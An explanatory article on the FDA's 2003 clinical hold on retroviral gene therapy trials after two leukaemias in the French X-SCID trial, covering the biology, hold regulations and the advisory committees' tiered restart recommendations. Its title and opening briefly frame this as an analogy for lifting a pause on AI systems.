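# Which gene therapy trials could restart after the FDA's 2003 hold, and whether an AI pause could be lifted in the same way

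## What did the FDA halt in January 2003, and why?

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. In the first three years of US trials, researchers used only retroviral vectors, which are viruses that can no longer multiply but insert a gene permanently into the cell's DNA. On 14 January 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted every American trial that used retroviral vectors to put genes into blood stem cells, the long-lived bone marrow cells that produce all blood and immune cells, because two children in a French trial had developed leukaemia. Six weeks later, the FDA's outside advisers recommended that trials restart at different speeds. A pause on capable AI systems might in principle also be lifted one use at a time, and the 2003 decision is an example of people trying this approach.

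### A treatment that worked

The French trial was for X-SCID (X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency), an inherited lack of working immune cells. Boys with the condition have a defective gene for a protein called the common gamma chain. This protein is part of the receptors for six interleukins, chemical signals that immune cells need to grow. The boys' T cells never develop, their B cells do not work properly, and without treatment they die of infection within the first year of life.

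Doctors could already offer a bone marrow transplant. In December 2002, Christof von Kalle, the Cincinnati researcher who analysed the French patients' cells, presented survival figures to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on gene transfer research. According to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2002), he put survival at 80 to 90 percent after a transplant from a donor with identical tissue type, but at only about 60 percent after a half-matched transplant, from a parent or other relative who shares half of the patient's tissue type. Many survivors still needed antibody infusions.

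At the Necker Hospital in Paris, Alain Fischer and his colleagues took marrow from the child and selected the cells with the surface marker CD34, which include the stem cells. In the laboratory they exposed those cells to a retroviral vector, derived from a mouse leukaemia virus, that carried a normal copy of the gene. Then they infused the cells back into the child. They gave no chemotherapy beforehand to clear room in the marrow. This was unnecessary because T cells cannot grow without the common gamma chain, so the corrected cells had no competition. Within two or three months T cells appeared in the blood, and nearly all of them carried the vector, at about one copy per cell, as von Kalle explained at the committee's next meeting (NIH, *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee*, 2003).

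Nine of the 11 children regained working immune systems. Most had been between one and eleven months old at treatment, and many already had infections. This was widely seen as gene therapy's first clear success after a decade of failures, which is largely why the later decisions were hard.

### Two leukaemias near one gene

The fourth child in the trial received his cells at the age of one month and recovered from chickenpox two and a half years later. By the thirty-fourth month after treatment, one family of his T cells was multiplying out of control. The count rose from 7,000 per microlitre of blood to 80,000 and then past 300,000, and his doctors began chemotherapy. The fifth child, who received his cells at three months, had normal counts up to month 31. At month 34 he had anaemia, an enlarged spleen and, like the fourth child, acute T-cell leukaemia. Fischer told the NIH committee that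 these two had been the youngest and healthiest of the 11 at the time of treatment. In February 2003, both were doing well after chemotherapy.

The cause was insertional mutagenesis, the damage done when an inserted gene lands near one of the cell's own genes and switches it on or off. A retroviral vector carries strong genetic switches that can act on a neighbouring gene from some distance and in either direction. In the fourth child's leukaemic cells, the vector was inside the gene LMO2, facing backwards, and in the fifth child's it was about 3,000 bases in front of the same gene, facing forwards. LMO2 normally helps form blood and is inactive in mature T cells. Geneticists had first found it at the points where chromosomes break and rejoin in patients with T-cell leukaemia.

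How often should such an accident happen? Von Kalle made a simple estimate. Chromosome breaks up to about 30,000 bases from LMO2 can switch the gene on, and the human genome is about 3 billion bases long. If the vector lands at random, the chance that a given insertion falls in the dangerous stretch is

30,000 ÷ 3,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The NIH minutes list both lengths in kilobases (thousands of bases). This must be a mistake, since it would make the genome a thousand times too long, but it doesn't affect their ratio.

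The children received between 2 million and 150 million modified cells each. At one insertion per cell, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would put the vector in the dangerous stretch in 20 to 1,500 cells per child. Von Kalle's own figure was 500 to 1,000, which fits the larger doses. Naomi Rosenberg, a pathologist at Tufts University, made a broader calculation for the committee. She assumed that the cell has some 200 genes that can promote cancer, each with a target of about 1,000 bases, and calculated that 1 insertion in 15,000 would hit one of those targets.

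On these numbers, almost every child in the trial had received cells with a dangerous insertion, yet nine of the 11 had no leukaemia. Most such cells must therefore never cause the disease. Von Kalle similarly reasoned that if every insertion near LMO2 led to cancer, the doctors would have seen cases sooner and in more children. His team had found two insertions near LMO2 in a third child who showed no abnormal growth of cells. The leukaemic cells also had further damage, a rearrangement between chromosomes 6 and 13 in the fourth child and an extra chromosome 10 in the fifth. The therapeutic gene may also have contributed, because it encodes a growth receptor, which could promote the growth of a cell in which a cancer gene is already active.

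The assumption that the virus inserts itself at random was also doubtful. Naomi Rosenberg described conflicting studies, one of which had found that HIV, a different kind of retrovirus, inserts itself disproportionately into active genes. LMO2 is active in the CD34-bearing cells that Fischer's team had modified. If the mouse virus also inserted itself disproportionately into active genes, the true rate was higher than 1 in 100,000.

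In January 2003, researchers understood the first step towards the cancer fairly well but barely understood the later ones. The first step was common to every trial that used a retrovirus to put genes into blood stem cells, but nobody knew whether the later steps were unique to X-SCID.

### What a clinical hold is

The FDA stops a trial by issuing a clinical hold. A sponsor, usually a company or a hospital, must file an investigational new drug application before it tests a new medicine on people. Under section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FDA's *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, a hold is an order to the sponsor to delay a proposed study or suspend one already running. The sponsor may recruit no new patients, and those already in the study should come off the experimental treatment unless the agency permits otherwise for their safety.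 Stopping treatment could do little for patients whose stem cells already carried the new gene, since nobody can take it out again, so these patients could only be monitored.

The regulation lists the permissible grounds. For a Phase 1 trial, the first test of a treatment in people and the stage of all the SCID gene therapy trials, there were five:

- patients face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
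- the investigators lack the training or experience for the study;
- the investigator brochure, the document that informs trial doctors about the product, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks;
- a trial in a life-threatening disease shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm reproduction.

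For later phases the FDA may also object that the design of the study cannot meet its aims.

A hold need not cover every study under an application. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles gene therapy, used the term "partial clinical hold" for an order that stops only part of the proposed work (FDA, *Issuance of and Response to Clinical Hold Letters for Investigational New Drug*, 1999). The agency might let one protocol proceed and stop another, or let the first stage of a protocol proceed and delay the next until it has reviewed more data. It can also replace a complete hold with a partial one. When a sponsor has answered all the agency's objections, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and it may lift the hold, keep it, or let the trial go ahead under restrictions that the sponsor had not proposed.

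Legally, then, even a sweeping halt consists of separate orders to separate sponsors, and the FDA can lift them one at a time. A sponsor must wait for the FDA's permission to restart, even if the 30 days run out. These rules on resumption are still in force, according to the current federal text in the eCFR.

### From three trials to thirty

Fischer's team identified the first leukaemia in August 2002. The FDA then put on hold the three American trials most like the French one, all in children with SCID. On 10 October it consulted its Biological Response Modifiers Advisory Committee (the FDA committee), a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The agency asked whether investigators needed to supply more data or take further measures before SCID trials went ahead.

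*FDA's Biological Response Advisory Committee* (Wilson and Simek, 2002), a summary by two FDA scientists, records the discussion. The committee weighed gene therapy against the half-matched transplant, which could save up to 90 percent of patients treated as newborns but only 50 to 75 percent of those treated later, depending on the hospital. It noted that many accepted cancer treatments can themselves cause cancer. It advised that "Trials should proceed", but would have excluded children with a fully matched donor. It wanted consent forms to describe the leukaemia plainly and, where there was doubt, to lean towards blaming the gene therapy. It also wanted patients' blood tested every three to six months for any single family of cells that was taking over. It rejected checking where the vector had landed before doctors infused the cells, because no laboratory could do that at the time.

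According to the same summary, the committee was not reassured by the almost clean safety record of earlier gene therapy trials, because a gene therapy that fails to transfer the gene is bound to be safe. The same reasoning weakens much of the reassurance offered three months later. Donald Kohn, who ran two of the halted trials, told Pollack (2003), in *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, that perhaps 40 or 50 American trials had put genes into the stem cells of more than 100 patients without a single such cancer. He added that most had had limited success or none. The French trial may have been the first to work well enough to reveal the danger.

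In the autumn of 2002, the first leukaemia could still be explained as bad luck. Two of the boy's relatives, one of them a sibling, had had childhood brain tumours, and at the December meeting David Sidransky of Johns Hopkins University, a member of the NIH committee, argued that the molecular evidence did not support the claim that the insertion had caused the disease. The second case made chance an unlikely explanation. Von Kalle estimated that a random insertion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling near LMO2, and both leukaemias in the same small trial had one there. Diane Wara, another committee member, told her colleagues in February 2003 that they could no longer regard the event as random.

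The FDA learned of the second case on 20 December, according to Science (2003). None of the three American trials had restarted by then, so the October advice never took effect. Fischer asked colleagues to keep the second case confidential until he had spoken to the families. The FDA spent the next three and a half weeks rechecking its adverse event reports from all retroviral trials and found no leukaemia caused by a vector. On 14 January, it put another 27 trials on hold.

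The FDA's public announcement named no legal ground for the hold. Philip Noguchi, the official in charge of gene therapy, said he saw no evidence that patients in the 27 trials were actually at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the first ground on the list. The grounds about missing information fit better. Applications and brochures written before the leukaemias omitted what was now the most important known hazard, and the FDA said that some trials might continue once their sponsors had updated these documents. This suggests that the FDA imposed the January 2003 hold more because nobody could yet assess the danger than because it had found the trials dangerous.

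### Where the agencies drew the line

The FDA defined the hold by vector and target cell. It covered trials that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells, "irrespective of the disease condition", according to the announcement reproduced in full in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003). The hold therefore included trials for AIDS and cancer as well as immune deficiency, but not trials that used retroviruses in other cells. Stem cells live long, divide many times and pass an insertion to all their descendants, which gives time and opportunity for the further damage that leukaemia requires.

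The FDA could have halted only the X-SCID trials, or only SCID trials in general, and there was some reason to think the risk was specific to them. In a statement that month, Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France Interferes With Continuation* (2003), Klaus Cichutek, vice president of Germany's regulator for gene therapy, suggested that the therapeutic gene itself might be an important factor. If he was right, most of the 27 trials were on hold for a hazard they did not share. But if the vector and the stem cell were enough to cause leukaemia without that gene, a hold on SCID trials alone would have left patients with other diseases exposed.

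Kenneth Weinberg, who was running SCID trials in Los Angeles, told the NIH committee in December 2002, after the first case, that he could not give patients a risk figure because he did not know which denominator to use. After the second case, the rate was 18 percent among the 11 French children, 13 percent among the 15 X-SCID patients treated worldwide by December 2002, and about 5 percent among the 42 patients treated by then for SCID of any type. Choosing among these figures required knowing which trials were alike in the ways that affected risk, and the FDA did not know that. So it halted the class of trials that shared the one step it understood. That seems defensible for a temporary measure, though it meant that the hold covered trials of very different merit.

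Pollack counted 30 trials on hold, about 15 percent of the 200 gene therapy trials then under way in the United States and half of the 60 that used retroviruses. He put the number of patients in the 27 newly halted trials at several hundred and called the halt the largest of its kind in gene therapy.

The NIH went further than the FDA. In a letter the same day, it urged investigators to stop enrolling and treating patients in any trial that used retroviruses in blood-forming cells of any sort, wording that covered mature immune cells as well as stem cells. Theodore Friedmann, who chaired the NIH committee, later explained that the letter was this broad because nobody had yet established that the leukaemia had started in a stem cell, and the French preparation had contained other cells too. Von Kalle and a colleague replied that the preparations were at least 85 to 90 percent CD34-bearing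 cells and could not have contained any mature T cells, because they came from children with X-SCID.

The letter was advice, whereas the FDA can order a trial to stop, but in practice the letter also held up trials. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania halted his own HIV trial, which used mature T cells, when he received it, despite what he described as hundreds of patient-years without a leukaemia. At the National Cancer Institute, the ethics board put off a decision on a pending trial in mature lymphocytes. Steven Rosenberg, who treated advanced melanoma there, told the NIH committee that ethics boards often treat its recommendations as requirements, and that patients eligible for his research had a median survival of less than a year. The precaution was therefore delaying research for people who were unlikely to live the nearly three years that the cancer had taken to appear.

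Germany had stopped all 16 of its trials with retrovirally modified cells after the first leukaemia case. It now kept its one blood stem cell trial on hold while preparing to lift the hold on two trials in lymphocytes. In London, a team that had continued treating X-SCID after the first case suspended its work.

From the first day, the FDA was willing to consider specific requests to resume trials in fatal or life-threatening disorders for which patients had no viable alternative treatment. Sponsors had to tell past and new patients about both leukaemia cases and have a plan to monitor for more. Noguchi said he might release some trials before the advisers met on 28 February if the shutdown was likely to harm patients more than the treatment. The FDA would therefore consider the disease being treated when sponsors asked to restart trials, although it had not done so when deciding which trials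 to stop.

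## What did the advisers recommend in February 2003?

In February 2003, two committees of outside experts met to consider how the halted research might restart. The NIH committee met on the 10th and the FDA committee on the 28th. The FDA committee's advice mattered more because only the FDA could lift a hold. The FDA committee's chair, Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute, and another member, David Harlan, also took part in the NIH meeting.

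### The NIH committee narrows its advice

NIH staff asked the committee which retroviral trials should go ahead, what changes they needed, whether the type of modified cell mattered, and what investigators should tell past and future patients. Germany had just answered similar questions for its own trials. According to the minutes published by NIH, Klaus Cichutek reported by telephone that German experts had met on 4 February and reached a separate decision on each trial:

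- a trial that put a "suicide gene", which lets doctors kill the modified cells later, into donated lymphocytes could continue with a new consent form;
- a trial in rheumatoid arthritis could continue after changes to its protocol;
- a trial in HIV could continue only with tighter limits on who could enrol;
- a trial in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder of the white blood cells, stayed on hold, with more discussion to come in April.

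The German experts had considered the patients' age and disease, the type and number of modified cells, the number of vector copies in each cell, and how much the cells were likely to multiply in the body.

Friedmann, the committee's chairman, offered a draft that dealt mainly with improving the research. It covered vector design, archives of patients' cells, studies of how to control where a vector inserts itself, and data sharing between countries. Bernard Lo, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that investigators whose trials were on hold would probably want to restart them rather than redesign them, and that they needed advice on how to judge the risk.

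Lo proposed wording for the trials on hold, with two possible grounds for accepting the risk. One was that the patient was unlikely to live long enough to develop a cancer from the inserted gene. The other was that the risk was probably much lower than in the X-SCID trial, because the modified cells would die sooner and have no growth advantage. His examples were mature lymphocytes and joint-lining cells that a surgeon would later remove in a knee replacement. He also wanted enough prospective benefit to balance the risk, and a consent process that explained what nobody yet knew.

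The committee and its guests disagreed about what should count as a benefit. Terry Kwan, a committee member, argued that even patients who had no other options and were willing to take the risk should join only if someone could reasonably expect to gain. Richard Junghans, who was developing T-cell treatments for cancer in Boston, answered that Phase 1 trials are not meant to help the people in them and cannot be held to that standard. The two disagreed less than it seems, because Kwan would have accepted a gain for future patients or for the field. Dale Hammerschmidt of the University of Minnesota agreed that knowledge could be a benefit but added that a patient's consent cannot make an unreasonable risk acceptable.

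Carl June urged the committee to confine itself to X-SCID rather than try to write general rules, since the risk differed from trial to trial. Philip Johnson of Columbus Children's Hospital suggested starting with what would happen to children with X-SCID who did not get gene therapy. That turned the discussion to transplants. Harlan proposed that children with X-SCID should enter a trial only if a transplant had failed or was unavailable. Baruch Brody, an ethicist on the committee, noted that the rules for research on children already set a similar limit, allowing a child to join such a trial only if no other treatment offered a better balance of risk and benefit.

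Some of the doctors most involved with SCID were more cautious than the committee. Ricardo Sorensen, whose clinic was following the fifth French child, said gene transfer could no longer be justified for SCID until researchers knew more. Harry Malech, who led an X-SCID trial at NIH, said he would not proceed for a year or two, whatever the committee decided. The restrictions on X-SCID trials had less practical effect than they might have, because one of the few American investigators who could have treated these children had already chosen to wait.

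### Why the final text still mentioned other trials

The committee then voted 9 to 1 to limit its recommendations to SCID trials, which meant dropping Lo's wording. The minutes do not name the member who voted against or give a reason. Later that day, the committee voted 10 to 0 to adopt its final text, which nevertheless contains a paragraph on other trials.

The committee made two recommendations. The first would limit retroviral gene transfer for X-SCID to patients whose transplant from an identical or half-matched donor had failed, or who had no suitable donor. Reviewers could make exceptions case by case if new data or special circumstances justified them. Second, the committee found too little evidence of harm from retroviral vectors to stop any other gene transfer studies, including those for other forms of SCID. Such studies might be justified if their investigators had weighed the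 risks and benefits and had proper plans for consent and monitoring.

The minutes do not record how the other trials came to be included in the committee's text, but two things probably contributed. The committee based that text on its December recommendations, and the contents page of the December minutes, from NIH (2002), lists separate advice for X-SCID and non-X-SCID studies. The committee also had to address NIH's broadly worded letter of 14 January, and James Childress, another member, said it needed to offer some advice about it. If the committee had not mentioned the other trials, hospital ethics boards might have kept treating the letter as an instruction to stop. The two votes are therefore compatible. The committee declined to write criteria for trials outside SCID, but said it saw no case for stopping them.

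In practice, the condition on X-SCID meant that a child had to try a transplant first, because nearly every child has a parent who could donate. Christof von Kalle told the committee that none of the 11 French children had a family donor with identical tissue type, but all had a potential half-matched donor. Under the new rule, probably none of the 11 could have had gene therapy as a first treatment, unless doctors had judged the half-matched donor unsuitable.

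The committee also changed its description of the risk, concluding in its final text that gene transfer had been a cause of both leukaemias and that the disease was a "serious inherent risk" of the French study, not a random event. It counted two cases among the nine children in whom the modified cells had taken hold, but said nobody could yet determine the overall frequency. It described the improvement in patients with other forms of SCID as only mild to moderate.

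NIH's director approved the recommendations, which became NIH policy. NIH published them on 20 March, after the FDA committee had met. The NIH committee had planned to discuss the matter again in early March but decided not to. Its executive secretary, Stephen Rose, told BioWorld (2003) that the committee first needed to work out which questions remained, such as which animals to use in tests and how long to keep patients' samples. He said it would have a clearer direction after the FDA's advisers had met.

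### The FDA committee's three tiers

The FDA committee spent 28 February discussing the safety of retroviral vectors in Silver Spring, Maryland. The agenda in FDA's *Cellular, Tissue and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2003) set aside an hour for speakers from the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Limiting Gene Therapy Tied to Cancer*, the agency had asked the panel to examine the French trial in detail and advise whether similar American studies, under way or planned, should go forward. Before the meeting, the FDA's Philip Noguchi spoke of a "poignant dilemma" for patients who could gain better health at the risk of leukaemia, as quoted in Marshall's *Second Child in French Trial Is Found to Have Leukemia*.

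The committee divided the 30 suspended trials into three groups. It was strictest about X-SCID and set looser terms for the one ADA-SCID trial. ADA-SCID is a related immune deficiency caused by a lack of the enzyme adenosine deaminase, and doctors can also treat it with an enzyme drug. The committee was most willing to let the other 27 trials resume.

Reporters described the terms differently. A Reuters report appeared in Tufts Journal's *FDA panel endorses resumption of some genetic trials*, and California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* (2003) summarised coverage in the Washington Post and the New York Times. Two trade press articles, Coghill's *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort* (2003) and Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis*, covered parts of the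 advice.

| Trials | Reuters, in Tufts Journal | Washington Post, in California Healthline | Trade publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-SCID | On hold for 18 months to two years, except for children whose transplant or cord blood infusion had failed or who would otherwise die (unanimous) | Only for patients who had exhausted all other treatments | Only where no other treatment was available (Coghill) |
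| ADA-SCID | No separate terms | Less stringent criteria than for X-SCID | No separate terms |
| The other 27 | Could proceed if patients had no acceptable alternative (19 to 1) | Could resume if investigators fully informed patients of the new risks and monitored them for leukaemia | Case by case, according to risk and benefit (Pink Sheet) |

The accounts agree in substance on X-SCID, because a hold with exceptions for children who have no other hope allows treatment of the same patients as a rule that gene therapy must be the last resort. Only Reuters gave a time period. It reported that the panelists were unanimous but gave no tally, so they may have agreed without a formal vote.

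The disagreement over the other 27 trials matters more. Suppose one of them was for AIDS, which patients could already treat with antiviral drugs. That trial could restart under the Post's account once its investigators had rewritten the consent form and planned the blood tests, but under Reuters' account it might have to stay closed because its patients had an acceptable alternative. The Pink Sheet's version fits either account, since any comparison of risk and benefit includes the quality of the alternatives. The FDA's later conduct fits the Post's version better, because the agency looked at monitoring and consent when it re-examined the 27 trials that spring. Of these accounts, only Reuters' gives the 19 to 1 vote, and none names the dissenter or gives a reason for the dissent. The FDA's meeting index lists a transcript, summary minutes and the written questions, which should settle the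 exact wording.

The accounts also differ on how many of the three SCID trials suspended in autumn 2002 were for X-SCID. Reuters said all three were, while the Post counted two for X-SCID and one for ADA-SCID. The Post is probably right. At the NIH meeting, Noguchi had called them simply SCID trials, which is consistent with a mixture. In March 2005, when the FDA had again suspended three SCID trials, its advisers recommended that two resume only for patients who had not responded to reasonable alternatives, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene*. That also suggests two X-SCID trials and one of another kind.

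### Salomon's two more years

Salomon said he needed about two more years before he could say how safe the treatment was. Until then, whatever its benefits, he was "not comfortable supporting it anymore unless there is no alternative", according to a Post report quoted by California Healthline. He explained that the leukaemias had taken years to appear, so most of the treated children might still be at risk without anyone being able to tell.

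The rate of leukaemia was still very uncertain when the committee met. Both French cases had appeared about 34 months after treatment. The second child fell ill in late 2002, so he was about 36 months past treatment at the time of the meeting. If Fischer's team numbered its patients in the order of treatment, as seems likely, he was the fifth of 11, and doctors had followed the six children after him for less than three years. Perhaps only five children had passed the point at which the disease had appeared, and two of those five had it. The rate of 18 percent for all 11 children could therefore have been much too low, or about right if no further cases followed. By February 2005, every child treated before about April 2002 would have passed month 34, which would have made the estimate far more reliable.

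Other members of the committee feared that more of the children already treated for X-SCID would develop leukaemia, the Los Angeles Times reported. Some researchers had hoped the meeting would produce a way to reduce the risk while keeping the benefit, but it did not. The delay was meant for research as well as observation. John Coffin, a Tufts University microbiologist on the panel, told Reuters that researchers had to work out how to prevent further cases.

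Older studies could not make the wait unnecessary. That spring, a committee of the American Society of Gene Therapy reviewed earlier animal and human studies that had used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. According to the June minutes from NIH, it found no family of cells growing out of control and no insertion near LMO2 or other cancer genes. But the animals usually did not have the disease being treated, and the inserted genes had not helped the cells grow, as the X-SCID gene apparently did. In most of the studies, researchers had not kept the animals alive long enough for such a delayed leukaemia to appear.

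### The FDA's reply and the holds that followed

In a statement after the meeting, the FDA said it would review the recommendations. It also said it would "actively consider" requests to run trials for patients with fatal or life-threatening conditions and no other treatment options, as the New York Times reported. The agency had made almost the same offer in January. The statement did not commit the FDA to the committee's three groups of trials or to a period of two years.

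The FDA then corresponded with the individual investigators about the 27 non-SCID trials. Noguchi described the status of this review at the American Society of Gene Therapy's annual meeting in June 2003, and Friedmann reported on that meeting to the NIH committee on 18 June. According to his slides, *Review of Selected ASGT Annual Meeting Sessions related to Retroviral Vectors*, the FDA was re-evaluating the 27 studies based on investigators' replies about patient monitoring and informed consent, and had received 13 acceptable replies.

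Within 16 weeks of the committee's advice, 13 of the 27 trials had satisfied the FDA on both points. Those trials were probably free to restart by June, but the slides do not show that the agency had lifted their holds. The slides also do not include names or dates for individual trials, or the status of the three American SCID trials. They do not show whether the other 14 investigators had sent inadequate replies or none at all. The FDA asked the 27 investigators for the same safeguards that its committee had recommended for the SCID trials in October 2002, before the second leukaemia.

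On 6 March, a week after the FDA committee's meeting, the NIH committee reviewed the updates that investigators had filed between November and January. According to the NIH minutes, the investigators in one retroviral trial, for patients receiving bone marrow transplants for relapsed Hodgkin's disease, had decided not to change their consent form in response to the French cases. Their trial was a marking study, in which the inserted gene serves only to label cells so that doctors can track them, and they thought leukaemia was much less likely. The committee was not sure that marking studies were safer. It also pointed out that the risk might be harder to accept in such a study, because the inserted gene could not benefit the patient.

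The consent form for another trial, for germ-line tumours, already listed insertional mutagenesis as a possible harm, and the investigators planned no changes because they had stopped enrolling patients. The committee still wanted doctors to tell past participants in such studies about the French cases, and thought some participants might need more frequent tests. By June, several investigators had rewritten their consent forms or asked existing patients to consent again. Diane Wara, who reported these changes to the committee, credited the FDA and NIH for them.

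A finding in animals raised a further question about what to tell patients. The investigators of a trial in Fanconi's anaemia, an inherited failure of the bone marrow, reported leukaemias and related blood disorders in control animals. These animals had received CD34-bearing cells that researchers had treated with growth factors in the laboratory but not exposed to the vector. The growth factors might therefore be a hazard that a warning about insertional mutagenesis would not cover. The committee wanted more research before drawing a conclusion.

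### Doubts about putting transplants first

Other countries set different restrictions. Japan kept its X-SCID and ADA-SCID trials on hold and let other gene transfer trials proceed, whereas the American advisers had recommended looser terms for ADA-SCID. Italy decided case by case. Germany had let trials resume, though the slides and the minutes differ on whether all of its retroviral trials could resume or only some.

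British advisers disagreed with the NIH committee about transplants. A joint working party of two government advisory bodies met in March and made 29 recommendations, which NIH staff presented to the committee in June. For X-SCID, it wanted a decision for each child based on the severity of the disease, the child's condition and the likely result of conventional treatment, rather than a general ranking of the half-matched transplant above gene therapy. For future trials in any disease, however, it wanted to limit retroviral gene transfer into blood stem cells to life-threatening conditions with no other acceptable treatment. If the Post's account of the 28 February meeting is right, the British advice was less strict than the American advice on X-SCID but stricter on most other diseases.

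The French team planned to wait about a year before enrolling more children with X-SCID. During that time it would follow its existing patients and test modified vectors in animals. It would then decide on each child separately, treat only those older than three months, and limit the dose to 1–10 million modified cells per kilogram of body weight. The team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London also planned to exclude younger infants, and to enrol only children for whom doctors could find no matched donor, related or unrelated. The age limit was based on only two sick children, one treated at one month old and the other at three months. Unlike the NIH rule, the London condition did not require a child to try a half-matched transplant first.

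Marina Cavazzana-Calvo, a member of the French team, gave figures at the June meeting that partly explain the European reluctance. Six children had received half-matched transplants while the X-SCID trial was enrolling. Three had died, two had recovered fully, and one was still in hospital four months later with a severe reaction of the donor's cells against the body. Gene therapy had worked in nine of 11 children, but two children had developed leukaemia. The comparison involves very few patients and was not randomised. Across Europe, 80 to 90 percent of children with the type of SCID that includes X-SCID survived for a year after a half-matched transplant, though many had poor T-cell function.

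Four months after the February vote, Friedmann suggested that the NIH committee might want to revisit its recommendation on X-SCID. Wara proposed that NIH first hold a small symposium to pool the results of half-matched transplants in all forms of SCID, and Friedmann agreed. The committee did not vote on changing the recommendation.

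## Was it the severity of the disease that decided which trials restarted?

X-SCID, usually fatal in infancy without treatment, was one of the deadliest diseases in the halted trials. Yet in February 2003 the FDA's advisers set the strictest terms for X-SCID trials and looser ones for 27 others, including some for AIDS, which drugs could already treat. If severity had decided the order, the X-SCID trials should have been among the first to restart.

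The advisers' change of mind is the clearest evidence that severity did not decide which trials restarted. In October 2002, after one case of leukaemia, the committee wanted the SCID trials to go ahead. It thought the risk "too low to deprive desperate children of treatment", according to a press report quoted in California Healthline's *FDA Panel Calls for Resumption of Suspended Gene Therapy Trials*. BioCentury's *Abstinence may not be safer* (2002) gives a more guarded account, in which the panel could not tell whether gene therapy was riskier than the alternatives and reasoned that clinical trials exist to find out. Less than five months later, after a second child developed leukaemia, the same committee would accept gene therapy for X-SCID only as a last resort, although the disease was as deadly as before and the transplants were the same.

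Severity also makes it hard to explain why the committee set looser terms for ADA-SCID than for X-SCID, since ADA-SCID patients had an extra option, the enzyme drug. One likely reason is that the ADA gene encodes an enzyme rather than a growth receptor, and the FDA had found no vector-caused leukaemia outside the French trial. Transplants also work less well in ADA-SCID. *Autoimmune Dysregulation and Purine Metabolism in Adenosine Deaminase Deficiency*, a later review, cites an analysis of 106 patients in which 86 percent survived a transplant from a matched sibling but only 43 percent survived a half-matched one. Fewer than a fifth of patients have a matched donor in the family.

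### Four questions about each trial

At the NIH committee's meeting on 10 February 2003, its executive secretary, Stephen Rose, presented a list of what members should take into account. According to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003), it included the seriousness of the condition, other therapies, any existing tendency to cancer, the vector, the gene, the evidence of benefit, and whether the modified cells would outgrow the rest. Bernard Lo added the patients' life expectancy. Most of this comes down to four questions:

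- How deadly is the disease?
- Is there another treatment, and how well does it work?
- How likely are this vector, this gene and this type of cell to cause cancer?
- Will the patient live long enough for a cancer to appear?

The FDA's rules for life-threatening illness already linked severity to the quality of alternative treatments. *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses* (1988), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a disease as life-threatening if death is likely unless its course is interrupted. X-SCID meets that definition however good transplants become, because the definition concerns the untreated disease. The rules state that doctors and patients generally accept greater risks in treating such an illness than a milder one. But when the FDA decides whether to approve a drug for sale, it considers the severity of the disease together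 with "the absence of satisfactory alternative therapy".

Those rules on risk and benefit apply to marketing approval, so they did not determine when the FDA should lift a clinical hold. The agency still combined the same two conditions in its January 2003 offer to consider early restarts. X-SCID met only one of them. It was fatal if untreated, but most of the children could have a transplant, and most who had one survived.

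### Patients who might not live to develop leukaemia

Lo's two reasons for accepting the risk were patients' short life expectancy and a much lower risk than in the French trial. The first reason fits Steven Rosenberg's melanoma patients, whose survival rate he put at only 3 percent.

Suppose that 3 of every 100 such melanoma patients live long enough to be at risk, and that 60 percent of those develop leukaemia, which is about the highest rate consistent with the French results. Fewer than two in 100 would develop leukaemia, while about 97 would die of melanoma. Even a very high risk of leukaemia from the vector would hardly affect the group's prospects.

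This argument is weaker if the treatment works, because a patient whose melanoma disappears will live long enough to be at risk of leukaemia. Rosenberg told the committee that some patients had already responded to infusions of their own tumour-fighting lymphocytes. Still, a patient who recovered and then developed leukaemia three years later would probably have lived longer than without treatment.

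A successful treatment would give children with X-SCID decades of life, during which a cancer could appear. X-SCID was also deadly mainly when untreated, whereas melanoma killed patients despite the available treatments. Severity therefore supported taking the risk in melanoma much more than in X-SCID.

Carl June's argument was about the type of cell. He based it on the hundreds of patient-years without a leukaemia among people given modified mature T cells. If there are no cases in 300 patient-years, the annual rate is unlikely to exceed about 1 percent. In the French trial, two of nine children had fallen ill within about four years at most, a rate of at least 5 percent a year. The comparison supports June, but it depends on how long each patient was under observation. Following 300 patients for one year each would reveal almost nothing about the risk of a cancer that takes three years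 to appear.

There were also biological reasons to expect a lower risk from mature T cells. Richard Junghans, who was putting new receptors into these cells to make them attack tumours, told the committee that the cells do not live long. His patients had advanced breast, lung or bowel cancer and typically survived for only 6 to 12 months, so both of Lo's grounds applied to his research.

Neither ground applied to X-SCID. The modified cells included long-lived stem cells, and the patients were infants, a combination that worried June. The inserted gene also gave cells an advantage over those without it. Warren Leonard, an NIH immunologist, said nobody knew whether making the common gamma chain continuously could itself promote leukaemia. Similar gene transfer had restored immunity in mice without ill effects, but researchers had not followed the mice for long. Harry Malech, who had decided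 to delay his own X-SCID trial, said his concerns did not necessarily extend to other gene transfer trials.

The case for leniency was weaker for the other 27 trials than for those using mature T cells. The 27 trials used the same kind of vector in the same kind of cell as the French trial, and differed mainly in the gene. The advisers had a plausible biological reason to expect a lower risk, but little evidence from patients, since most of the earlier treatments had barely worked.

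### What a patient can agree to, and what a child cannot

Junghans argued that adults facing death should hear all the facts and then have the right to choose whether to take part. Dale Hammerschmidt thought consent did not excuse an unreasonable risk, but someone might accept a reasonable one for the sake of other people.

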